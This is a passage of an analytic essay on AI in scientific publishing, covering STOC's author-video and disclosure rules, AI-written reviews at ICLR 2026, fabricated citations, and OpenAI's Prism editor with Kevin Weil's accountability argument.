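- Each author can submit at most five papers.
- Authors' names are visible to reviewers.
- All submissions are public, which is meant to discourage unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaking confidentiality.
- An author has to record a video explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers can use AI, but must disclose substantial use.

The most unusual rule requires a video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes and allow AI to help with the slides, but one of the authors has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the talks (1,665 of them at 20 minutes each would last 555 hours), but they can reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

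That rule checks whether an author understands the result, which Lean can't do. The check is imperfect because a nervous speaker may explain a proof badly despite understanding it, and a confident one can rehearse an explanation written by AI. The committee also received more than the 1,200 to 1,600 submissions it had thought likely, even with the limit of five per author.

Reviewers use AI too. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis that classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, although the conference prohibited this. When they compared human and AI reviews of the same papers, the AI reviews gave scores about one point higher on average and placed less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. If the reviews were classified correctly, AI was weakest at judging whether a result matters, which also cannot be checked with a test.

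### Weil's reply

At Prism's launch, Kevin Weil responded to the worry about fake citations by saying that scientists still had to check their own references. According to Engadget, he also argued that building AI openly into scientists' tools would preserve accountability, and he opposed keeping it "at arm's length" or letting it work invisibly in the background.

Weil is right about who is responsible, and conferences have moved toward his position. FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026. For 2027 it will allow such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). A ban is hard to enforce, and it gives people who use AI anyway a reason to hide it.

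But authors were already responsible for the references that Zhao and colleagues studied, and most of the fabricated ones still reached publication. Making authors responsible helps only if someone checks their work. Experts gave OpenAI's 722 manuscripts unusual attention, and the company withdrew three within a day and revised 14 others. An ordinary paper may have two or three reviewers and very few readers.

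Weil's argument about openness also has a gap. Prism's diff showed the author what the model had changed, but readers and reviewers saw only the finished paper and depended on the author to disclose the use of AI. STOC and FAccT now require that disclosure, so the accountability comes more from the conferences' rules than from having AI in the editor.

Building AI into an editor could help with references. The two librarians who tested Prism found no invented references, and Overleaf's citation reviewer suggests only papers from a database. An editor could also look up every entry in the bibliography before the author submits the paper. But Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references began to rise most steeply in mid-2024, and suggest that the spread of AI search and research assistants may be the reason. Making references easier to add may also make it easier for authors to cite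 papers they haven't read.

No published study appears to isolate Prism's effect on any of this. Prism launched 19 months after Kusumegi and colleagues' data end and five months after Zhao and colleagues' data end. Topaz and colleagues' data extend only about a month past the launch. Prism can't have caused the problems these studies found in papers written before it launched. To find out whether it has made those problems better or worse, researchers would have to compare similar papers written with and without it.
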